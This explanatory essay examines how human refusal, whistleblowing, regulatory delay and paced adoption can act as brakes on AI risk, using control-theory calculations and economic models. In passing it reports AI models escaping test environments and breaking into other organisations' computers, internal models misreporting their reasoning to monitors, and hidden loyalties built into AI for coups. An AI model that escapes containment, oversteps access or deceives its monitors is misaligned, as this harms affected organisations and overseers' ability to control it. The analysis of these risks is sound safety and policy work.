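The employees who build an AI model may know that it is dangerous long before any regulator examines it. Some may refuse to work on it, leak what they know or resign. Officials and soldiers can also refuse government orders they consider wrong.

Unions that bargain over automation mostly want to protect jobs and pay, so an employer can often settle with them by offering money. Other employees refuse to help deploy a system because they think it is dangerous. They object to the deployment itself, and may lose money by refusing.

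Refusal is a stronger brake when many people are needed to carry out an order. If a deployment needs 100 people and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 87%. With ten people, it is 18%. But one refusal won't stop the deployment if a manager can give the task to someone else, so refusal works only if it spreads or if the people who refuse are hard to replace.

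### What protests changed at AI companies

In 2018 Google employees learned that their company was helping Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 signed a petition against the work and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The protest changed Google's policy but did not stop the programme. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, and Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025.

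A whole company's refusal can fail in the same way. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

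OpenAI's staff showed much greater power in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. But the employees were not refusing a dangerous order, and some of the directors they helped to remove had been worried about safety. Staff who are hard to replace can therefore also use their power to weaken a brake.

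The resignations of autumn 2026 were about risk. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he left two months before his stock options would have vested. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon's posts drew 169 million views.

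Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. This was a real change. However, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

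Coxon may not have caused it, either. During the summer, AI models from both companies had escaped from test environments and got into other organisations' computers. Both companies paused some evaluations before he resigned, according to Fortune (2026), and an outside team had begun studying Anthropic's research in August. An unnamed source told Axios (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026) that the break-in at Hugging Face had already started a broader shift in how the companies thought about safety.

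David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI had even less visible effect. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay published on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and fixing problems afterwards guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. It has since adopted requirements that could slow releases, but it was already under pressure from the summer's incidents.

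By late November, the concern had spread well beyond the people who left. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Anthropic told Mills that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and gave the example of a recent model whose training it had delayed so that it could improve security.

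These sources describe a debate rather than a refusal to work. One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models for internal use, which could make refusal harder. A public launch needs lawyers, sales staff and people to write safety reports, whereas a company can use a model internally with far fewer people, and outsiders may never hear about it.

### When AI does the research

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

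The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers METR's estimate its most important new evidence. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power of 0.8). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

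Lifland and colleagues now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. The forecasting methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The group published quickly and warns that its modelling may contain errors. One method relies on employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which may be too high.

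If the forecast is right, a threat like the one OpenAI's staff made in 2023 could soon be far less effective. OpenAI could not have continued its research without those employees, but a company with superhuman AI researchers could keep going after losing its entire human research team. People might still improve on what the AI did alone, so their departure would hurt the company somewhat, but probably not enough to make it give up a model.

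Engineers at AI companies could become more powerful before they become less so. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. If a person still has to approve each change, an engineer who refuses can hold up much more code than one person could write. Dockers were powerful because they controlled the same kind of chokepoint. The engineer's power lasts only until a colleague or another model can give the approval.

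Scarce employees can threaten to leave, but those whom AI can replace can only tell others what they have seen.

### Whether objectors should leave

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, thinks that employees of AI companies who put safety first should leave now. In an open letter published by Transformer on 8 October, Bengio (2026) argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He has an interest in the outcome because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI and would like to hire some of these employees.

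Resigning in protest can weaken opposition inside a company, because the people who object are the ones who leave. If 20 members of a 100-person team have serious doubts and all of them resign, the company loses a fifth of the team but nearly all of its internal opposition. The remaining 80 may then approve a release that those who left would have challenged.

Staying does not guarantee influence either. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race would continue and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. Even people who want to stay and object can lose their position. OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team in February 2026, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). But *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed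 and said publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

Bengio's advice is strongest for researchers whose work mainly makes models more capable, because the company loses that work when they leave. It is weaker for someone who can block a release or see evidence of danger that nobody else would report. Resigning together with a stated demand would put more pressure on a company than resigning one at a time, and the AI Futures forecast suggests that staff may have only about a year to do this.

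Some people who leave a company can still scrutinise it. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, as he explains in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). But evaluators need access to do this well, and METR's experience with redactions shows that a company can still control much of what they publish.

### Soldiers, officials and coups

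Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply similar reasoning to governments in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize or keep power illegally has so far needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, but AI could do much of their work. A head of state might replace officials who refuse to cooperate with AI systems that obey only him, or a developer might secretly build loyalty to one person into systems that the army later buys. A small group could also gain an advantage by denying others access to the most capable AI for planning and cyberattacks.

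Kulveit and colleagues argue that a harmful industry may struggle to recruit people who disapprove of it, but could easily use capable AI workers instead.

Refusal by soldiers and security forces has sometimes decided who governs. In March 1917 soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired on crowds in Petrograd, then the Russian capital. The next morning they mutinied and persuaded other regiments to join them. The tsar abdicated three days later. In August 1991 hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but members of the KGB's Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

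On other occasions refusal has failed because commanders found someone else to carry out the order. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese army's 38th Group Army into Beijing against protesters. The authorities imprisoned him, other officers led the troops in, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly more.

People also obey when they could safely refuse, so human conscience is an unreliable safeguard against atrocities. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a German police battalion of about 500 men in occupied Poland. In July 1942 its commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel able to shoot Jewish civilians. Only about a dozen accepted at first, although more avoided the killing later.

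Developers could therefore try to make machines that refuse more reliably than people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and want independent experts to check them for hidden loyalties. Anthropic already asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, in a constitution that sets out how the model should behave. Machines cannot be threatened with prison for refusing, and testers can give a model thousands of simulated unlawful orders before an army uses it, which they could not do with soldiers.

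But copies of one model are likely to respond in the same way. If the model has a 2% chance of obeying an unlawful order, 100 copies may all refuse. If someone retrains it to obey, all 100 may comply, and there would be no other group of soldiers who could later change their minds. Tests may also miss the danger because, according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes misreport their reasoning to their monitors.

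Deciding what counts as unlawful is also difficult. A leader who controls the courts can make an abusive order legal, but an AI that overrules officials whenever it disagrees with them would also be dangerous. Using models from several developers would make it harder for one person to corrupt them all, but human soldiers and officials would still provide a check that does not depend on AI training. Keeping humans in roles that involve using force against a country's own citizens is probably worth the drawbacks.

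### Legal protection for whistleblowers

An employee who is easy to replace can still report a danger. California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers from punishing certain employees for warning the authorities about catastrophic risks, and requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. Its protections mainly cover people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so a researcher like Coxon, who worked on training models, might not be covered.

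Whistleblower laws also tend to protect reports to authorities more than statements to the public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Even if the allegation is justified, the dismissals may make other employees more hesitant to share what they know.

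Contracts can stop employees from criticising a company after they leave. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, now one of the AI Futures forecasters, left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though he risked losing shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares and released most former employees from the restriction. This change was more specific than anything most of the protests had achieved, and it made later criticism easier.

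Even strong protection from dismissal does not compensate employees for what they give up by reporting wrongdoing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers people who report financial wrongdoing 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Under AI laws that cap fines at $1 million, a similar scheme would pay at most $300,000, which is small compared with the value of many AI researchers' shares. Larger fines, or a fund that replaced lost pay, would reduce the financial loss from reporting.

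Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies record who challenged a decision but give the names only to an outside supervisor. They compare this protection with the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop production without punishment.

Whistleblower protection can remain after employees lose their bargaining power, but automation makes it harder to stay anonymous because fewer people know what a company is doing. A company may struggle to identify who reported a dangerous test if 200 people knew about it, but it can probably guess if only three did.

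### What to measure

Each company should count how many people would have to cooperate to carry out its most dangerous decisions, and estimate how long it would take to replace those who refused. It should count the people needed to release a model separately from those needed to use it internally. If either count fell, the company could tell that this brake was weakening before anyone had to refuse.

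Resignations are easier to count but are weaker evidence of the effect on the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend recording how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. Companies should record these changes before the outcome is known, along with any decision they made despite a written warning. For resignations, it is useful to compare what the company had already planned with what it did in the following months.

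Regulators should publish the number of reports they receive from employees of AI companies, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who made them lost their jobs within a year. Very few reports could mean that companies are safe or that employees are afraid to report, and anonymous staff surveys would help show which.

A legislature could similarly ask its armed forces and police how few people they would need to carry out an order to use force against a crowd. If that number falls from several hundred to five because machines do the rest, soldiers' willingness to refuse will protect the public much less, even if they are no more obedient than before.

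## How to check whether the brakes act in time

A regulator that takes six months to restrict a harmful AI system may be quick enough if the system's use doubles every two years, but far too slow if it doubles every month. Control theory, the branch of engineering used to keep aircraft, boilers and other systems close to a desired state, has methods for calculating how late a correction can arrive and still work. It also accounts for why strengthening a late correction can make matters worse.

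### A shower that responds late

Suppose water takes 10 seconds to flow from a mixer tap to the shower head, and it is coming out 10°C too cold. The bather turns the tap towards hot, feels no change and keeps turning. If this warms the water entering the pipe by 2°C a second, that water is already 10°C too hot when the first warmer water reaches the bather. The bather still feels cold for another five seconds and keeps turning, so the water entering the pipe reaches 20°C too hot. When that water arrives, the bather turns the tap too far the other way. If the bather turns the tap faster when the temperature is further off, each swing is larger than the last.

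A more patient bather starts by warming the water by 0.5°C a second and slows down as the water at the shower head gets closer to the right temperature. The temperature then overshoots by only about 0.4°C before it settles.

Both bathers correct in proportion to the error they feel. If x is how far the water entering the pipe is from the right temperature, T is the delay and b is the rate of correction, then

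x′(t) = −b x(t − T)

where x′(t) is how fast x is changing. The hasty bather corrects a fifth of the felt error each second, so b is 0.2 and bT is 2. For the patient bather bT is 0.5. The temperature settles only if bT is below π/2, or about 1.57, the exact limit given in *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016).

The limit comes from the borderline case, a swing that neither grows nor shrinks, such as x = cos ωt, where ω is the speed of the swing. Its rate of change is −ω sin ωt. If the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, then ωT = π/2 and the correction is −b cos(ωt − π/2) = −b sin ωt. The two match when b = ω, which gives bT = π/2. With a larger b or a longer T, the correction pushes the water further from the right temperature than it was before.

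### Adding growth

Shower water does not get hotter by itself, whereas the use of a new technology tends to grow until something stops it. Let x be the number of unsafe AI hiring systems in use. Without a brake the number grows at rate r, and the brake removes systems according to how many there were T months ago:

x′(t) = r x(t) − k x(t − T)

The brake's strength is k. If there were 1,000 unsafe systems six months ago and k is 0.12 a month, the brake removes 120 this month.

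The brake can be too weak to stop growth. When the number of systems is steady at x, growth adds rx systems a month and the brake removes kx, so k has to exceed r. A weaker brake slows growth but doesn't stop it. If the number of systems would otherwise double every 12 months, a brake with a strength k of 0.04 and a six-month delay stretches the doubling time to about 30 months.

The brake can also be too strong given how late it acts. Officials then keep tightening restrictions after the unsafe systems are gone, so the restrictions affect harmless systems instead. When officials relax the restrictions, unsafe use rebounds before anyone reacts.

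The upper limit on k again comes from a swing that neither grows nor shrinks. Putting x = cos ωt into the equation gives two conditions:

k cos ωT = r and k sin ωT = ω

Write θ for ωT, which measures how far through the cycle the correction arrives. Dividing one condition by the other gives

rT = θ / tan θ, with k = r / cos θ

For θ between zero and a quarter of a cycle, tan θ is larger than θ, so rT must be below 1. Each rT below 1 has one matching θ, which gives the largest workable k. As rT approaches 1, θ shrinks to zero and the largest workable k falls to r, the smallest. When rT is 1 or more, no strength works. Gjurchinovski and Urumov (2010), in *Variable-delay feedback control of unstable steady states in retarded time-delayed systems*, prove the same result in the form T < arccos(r/k) / √(k² − r²), and show that lengthening the delay beyond this limit never restores stability.

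The doubling time is 0.693/r, so the delay must be shorter than 1.44 doubling times. In that time, unchecked use would grow about 2.7-fold.

If use doubles every 12 months, the growth rate r is 0.058 a month. With a six-month delay, k must be between 0.058 and about 0.23. With a 12-month delay, it must be between 0.058 and about 0.097. If the delay is longer than 17.3 months, no value of k works.

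### How fast AI was growing in 2026

Nobody publishes a growth rate for risky AI use, but related measures suggest how fast it could grow. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months, and the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled roughly every month. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured in human working time, is growing tenfold a year, which means doubling every 3.6 months. METR previously estimated a doubling every seven months.

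| What is growing | Doubling time | Longest workable delay | Workable k at a 6-month delay | Workable k at a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 12 months | 17.3 months | 0.058–0.226 | 0.058–0.097 |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | 9 months | 13.0 months | 0.077–0.215 | 0.077–0.087 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 5.4 months | 7.9 months | 0.127–0.187 | None |
| Length of software tasks AI can complete | 3.6 months | 5.2 months | None | None |
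| OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents | 1 month | 1.4 months | None | None |

The row for agent capacity is probably the most relevant to adoption, because the supply of chips limits how many agents companies can run. If risky use grew that fast, a brake with a six-month delay would have to remove, each month, between 13% and 19% of the number from six months earlier, and few regulators could be that precise. The last row describes researchers at a single company, who are among the most enthusiastic users, so it is closer to an upper bound.

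California took 22 days to suspend Cruise, which is within every limit in the table. Character.AI took 21 months after a boy's death to restrict under-18s, and major legislation usually takes years. Both of these delays exceed every limit.

Growth rates also change, so a brake that passes the test one year can fail it the next, even if the brake itself stays the same. According to Epoch AI, growth in new computing capacity slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speed-up starting in April 2024.

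### When automation weakens the brake

Automation weakens any brake that relies on people being needed for the work. If a share h of the brake's original strength is left, it removes hk instead of k. Suppose k was 0.12, the delay is six months and use doubles every 12 months. The brake then stops working when 0.12h falls below 0.058, which happens once h is below about 0.48.

A brake's human dependence therefore determines whether it could still work under full automation. With these figures, a brake that gets 40% of its force from the need for people would keep a strength of 0.072, which is enough, while one that gets 60% of its force that way would be left with 0.048 and fail. A strike depends almost entirely on that need, so it would fail well before automation was complete.

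Faster growth can also make a brake fail, even if the brake doesn't weaken. If use grew as fast as the capacity to run agents, k would have to exceed 0.127, so a brake with a strength of 0.12 would fail.

Automation can also lengthen the delay if it leaves fewer employees to notice a fault. With a brake strength of 0.12 and a 12-month doubling time, the delay can rise from six months to about ten before the swings start to grow instead of dying away. At a 12-month delay, this brake is already too strong, and losing between a fifth and a half of its strength would help the swings die away. Shortening the delay is the better fix because it would solve the problem without weakening the brake.

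### Combining quick and slow brakes

Several brakes usually act on the same system, with different delays. A quick brake that is too weak to stop growth can still give slower ones more time. Suppose use doubles every 12 months, and customers' complaints almost immediately lead companies to withdraw 3% of unsafe systems each month. The monthly growth rate falls from 0.058 to 0.028, the doubling time rises to 25 months, and the longest workable delay for the courts or the legislature rises from 17 months to 36.

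If the quick brake is strong enough, the slow one can act after any delay without causing swings. The quick brake's strength, minus the growth rate, must be at least as large as the slow brake's strength. This condition comes from a theorem by the mathematician Hayes, which *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (Bernard and Crauste, 2014) sets out. With growth of 0.058, a quick brake of 0.12 leaves a margin of 0.062, so it could be combined safely with a slow brake of 0.05, even one that took five years to act.

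Bernard and Crauste also prove that, for a given average delay, a response that arrives all at once is the least stable. A regulator who knows only a brake's average delay can therefore use it in the formula and get a cautious answer. A brake that passes will also pass if its force is spread over time with the same average delay.

### When the people being regulated react

In the equations so far, companies do nothing in response to the brake except lose systems. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, studies a population that adjusts its behaviour to the punishment it expects. A share x of the population breaks the rules, which the paper calls radical behaviour. An institution punishes them with a probability p that depends on what that share was Δ steps earlier:

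x′(t) = x(t) (1 − x(t)) [a − C p(x(t − Δ))]

Here a is the advantage of breaking the rules and C is the cost of being punished. The share holds steady at a level x* where the expected punishment exactly cancels the advantage. It returns to that level after a disturbance only if the delay is shorter than

Δc = π / (2 C x*(1 − x*) p′(x*))

where p′(x*) is how steeply the probability of punishment rises with rule-breaking. This is the shower's limit again, with C x*(1 − x*) p′(x*) in place of b. In Itkin's numerical example, a is 2, C is 7, the steady share is about 63% and the critical delay is 0.47 time units. A steeper response makes the critical delay shorter.

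Itkin then simulated 240 agents in a network of six communities for 500 steps, with 50 runs for each setting. The agents could be loyal, moderate or radical. Some chose at random with fixed probabilities, whatever the institution did. Others reacted only to the latest alarm level. A third type learned from past rewards and punishments.

| Delay in steps | Runaway, fixed agents | Runaway, reactive agents | Runaway, learning agents |
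|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

Itkin counted a run as "runaway" if the radical share exceeded 40% at any time in its second half. In those runs, the average share over that half never went above 30%, so rule-breaking was swinging up and down rather than growing without limit. The percentage of runs counted as runaway depends heavily on the threshold. For reactive agents at a delay of 20 steps, it is 100% with a threshold of 30% and 64% with a threshold of 50%, although the order of the three agent types stays the same.

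Reactive agents did worst because they broke the rules whenever the alarm was low, which happened only because the institution was using old information. Learning agents remembered earlier punishments and took less advantage of these lulls. Fixed agents ignored the institution, so neither its delay nor its punishments could affect them.

The mechanism is plausible for AI firms, although the simulation's steps do not correspond to months and real companies have lawyers, competitors and plans. A company that loosens its safety checks whenever enforcement looks lax resembles a reactive agent, and one that remembers its last fine resembles a learning agent. Publishing past penalties and raising them for repeat offences might make more companies behave like learning agents.

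Itkin recommends gradual responses over sharp thresholds. With learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, the share of runaway runs rose from 16% to 64% as the institution's response went from very gradual to very sharp. A regulator would be responding sharply if it ignored complaints until they reached a fixed number and then suspended every licence. China's two robotaxi freezes had different causes, so they are not evidence of such a cycle.

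### Brakes with limited force

Many engineers first meet these limits by balancing a broomstick upright on one hand. A long stick tips slowly enough for most people to manage, but a very short one falls before anyone can react. In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, Stein (1989) used the broomstick to explain why anything that moves away from its target by itself is harder to control than something that doesn't. He argued that better mathematics cannot remove the difficulty, because it comes from how fast the thing diverges compared with how fast the controls can respond.

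Stein's main example was the X-29, an experimental American aircraft that was deliberately unstable and could not fly for long without a computer. Its controls responded reliably at speeds up to about seven times the speed of its instability. Several design teams failed to meet the usual safety margins, and the aircraft flew only under a special exemption. Stein suggested a ratio of at least ten. If we loosely treat the speed of a social brake as one divided by its delay, that ratio would require a response within 1.7 months for something that doubles every year. Control becomes impossible at the 17.3-month limit, so a sensible regulator would respond much sooner.

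Stein also stressed that controls with limited force can stabilise an unstable system only near its target. Suppose an agency has enough staff to remove 100 unsafe hiring systems a month. If their number grows by 5.8% a month, the agency can cope with up to about 1,730. Above that, growth adds more than 100 a month and the agency falls further behind, however quickly it detects each one. If the number grows as fast as the capacity to run agents, the limit falls to about 790.

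The Chernobyl reactor passed that point in April 1986. At low power, more steam made the reaction stronger, which produced more steam. The operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods and switched off automatic shutdown circuits. When the power began to rise, the controller inserted the available rods at full speed, but they moved too slowly and had too little effect. The power reached an estimated 100 times the reactor's rated capacity. Stein blamed the designers as well as the operators, because the designers had relied on written rules against running at low power when equipment could have prevented it.

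### How far to trust the calculation

The use of AI cannot keep doubling forever, because the number of potential users is limited. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. The share doubled about every 1.5 months, and two more doublings would bring it to 100%.

The limit on delay changes if growth slows near a ceiling. In the delayed logistic equation, the higher the level was T months ago, the lower the growth rate is now. According to *Stability and Hopf Bifurcation Analysis of the Delay Logistic Equation* (2012), the level settles if the growth rate times the delay is below π/2. For a 12-month doubling time, that allows a delay of 27 months instead of 17.3. This equation describes a brake that slows new adoption, such as a permit freeze, while the equation with k describes one that removes systems already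 in use. The limit of 1.44 doubling times depends on how the brake works, so no law should specify it. The equation with k can also produce negative numbers of unsafe systems, which have no literal meaning.

Regulators can act before harm occurs by refusing permits to faulty systems, which avoids any delay for faults that reviewers can foresee. Officials can also forecast use. If use doubles every year, it grows by about 41% in six months, so a six-month-old figure will be about 29% too low. Just adding 41% to the old figure makes the response stronger but no earlier, so it could cause more overshooting. A proper forecast also has to subtract the use that earlier restrictions have removed since the figure was collected.

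Forecasts of AI have often been wrong, too. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that the longest software tasks the best model could complete about half the time grew from roughly five hours to 12 between two models released two and a half months apart. The earlier trend implied between six and seven hours. The author does not take the 12 hours literally, but the trend's prediction was still far too low.

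A ban that officials can enforce stops risky use whatever the growth rate, even when it comes very late, so it is not a proportional response either. But use keeps growing until the ban takes effect. A ban that takes two years will apply to four times as many systems if use doubles every year, and 21 times as many if use grows 4.6-fold a year.

Measurement may be the most serious limitation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compare the growth of AI's capabilities with the growth of society's ability to control them, but note that neither has an agreed measure. They add that a widening gap does not prove control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may be stronger than needed.

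Some conclusions hold despite all this. The delay has to be judged against the doubling time, because growth rate times delay also determines the outcome in the logistic equation. Halving the doubling time halves the longest delay a brake can have and still act in time. Even a perfectly timed brake has to remove more than growth adds. Making a late brake stronger or more abrupt can also cause larger swings, as it did in Itkin's simulation. The precise ranges for k are much less reliable and are best used to compare brakes.

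### Checking a real brake

A regulator can make a rough check with ordinary records. Suppose it counted 1,000 unsafe hiring systems in January and 1,300 in July. During July, employers installed 75 more, and the regulator made them remove 40 based on its January count. Growth without the brake is 75 divided by 1,300, or 0.058 a month. The brake's strength is 40 divided by 1,000, or 0.04 a month, and the delay is six months.

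The delay is well within the limit of 17.3 months, so this brake is fast enough but too weak. Making it about one and a half times as strong would be just enough to stop the growth, and doubling its strength would leave some margin. If the delay had been two years, extra inspectors would not have solved the problem unless they also shortened the delay. In that case, the regulator would have done better to look for a quicker brake or to require permission before employers installed the systems.

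The regulator should count the 75 new systems separately from the net increase of 35. If it used the net figure, it would estimate growth at 0.027 a month and conclude that a strength of 0.04 was enough, even though the number of unsafe systems would keep rising.

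## How to choose a pace for adoption

Pacing means deliberately setting how fast companies develop or adopt AI. The faster AI use doubles, the less time a brake has to respond, so a government that cannot speed up its regulators can still gain time by slowing adoption. Economists have modelled two other benefits of slower adoption. People can discover harms before they become hard to undo, and workers who lose their jobs have more time to find new ones.

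### Waiting in order to learn

Suppose a country could install AI in all its hospitals to decide which emergency patients doctors see first, and that this would bring benefits worth $10 million a year. There is a 5% chance that the software has a serious fault, which would cost $500 million once hospitals had laid off the nurses who used to do the job. A one-year trial in a few hospitals would reveal such a fault 60% of the time. The trial is worth 5% × 60% × $500 million, or $15 million, which is more than the other hospitals would lose by waiting. If no fault appears, the chance that there is one falls to about 2%. A second year of the trial would then be worth only $6 million, less than the other hospitals would lose by waiting again, so the country should install the software in all of them.

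Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. After a disaster, some industries cannot switch back. An industry should adopt the new technology when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη [Qₒ / (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ / (ρ − gₙ)]

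The left side is the immediate gain from switching. Qₙ and Qₒ are the productivity of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the industry. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster. μ is the chance that one is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back, and δ is the size of the damage. gₙ and gₒ are the two technologies' growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so more industries should switch.

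In their example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, half of the industries that have adopted cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times an industry's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Their formula then gives these paths:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Industries that should have adopted, if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | The same, at 3.8% a year |
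|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

A technology that improves faster should take longer to reach every industry, but only if the damage it could do would exceed its benefits. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and its long-run benefits are so large that a short delay hardly reduces them. If the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

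The adoption paths in the example are too slow to use as a timetable for AI, because the example assumes that both technologies start out equally productive, so waiting loses no output at first. If the new technology were twice as productive from the start, then under the formula about a quarter of industries would adopt it immediately and the rest within about 23 years, even at the lower growth rate.

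Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how little they use the technology, though they acknowledge that people might learn more by using it early. Passengers discovered the Wuhan robotaxi fault when they got stuck in traffic, and nobody would have found it if the cars had stayed unused. If most faults appear only in use, the best policy is to start early on a small scale and expand slowly.

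### Giving workers time to move

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) studies workers who can leave a declining occupation only slowly. A new technology does their work more cheaply each year, which pushes down their wages until they move to other work. A temporary tax on the technology keeps their wages higher in the meantime.

The model is fitted to the automation of routine American jobs, such as clerical and factory work, from the mid-1980s. By 2007, the wages of workers who held these jobs in 1985 had grown 16% less than those of similar workers. The model matches this gap when only 2.7% of the affected workers move to unaffected work each year. At that rate, half would still be in the declining jobs after 26 years, not counting retirements. The best tax on automation was 7.5% to 10% for the first decade, fading to about 1% by 2020 in the version that faded fastest. It eliminated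 the affected workers' losses, which would otherwise have been 1% to 3% of their welfare.

Lehr and Restrepo found no gain from slowing the technology itself. A small tax discourages only the uses that barely save money, and it raises revenue that the government can return to people. Slower technical progress makes every use more expensive without raising revenue.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024) add in *Inefficient Automation* that displaced workers often cannot borrow. A worker whose pay drops from $60,000 to $40,000 may expect to recover within several years, but a bank won't lend against those future earnings, so the family must cut spending now. The employer ignores this when it decides how fast to automate. Slowing automation raises these workers' incomes in the years when they need money most, so it can make the economy more efficient even if the government does not care about equality.

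In Beraja and Zorzi's simulation of the US economy, the best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and disappears by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Workers in automated jobs gain the equivalent of 0.8% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. Paying each affected worker about $20,000 would help them as much as the tax does, but Beraja and Zorzi calculate that this would cost far more than the United States budgets for its programme for workers displaced by trade.

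Taxes of this size would do little to slow the most profitable uses of AI. If $5,000 of computing replaces an $80,000 employee, a 10% tax adds only $500. Lehr and Restrepo assume that automation saves only about 30%, which makes the decision to automate much closer. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue for taxing automation in such cases, where machines displace workers but barely raise productivity. A government would need a much higher tax or direct payments to protect people from the cheapest AI.

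A few governments have tried mild versions. Beraja and Zorzi note that South Korea reduced its tax credits for investment in automation and Nevada introduced a tax on autonomous vehicles. They add that the US tax system otherwise favours automation.

### What delay costs

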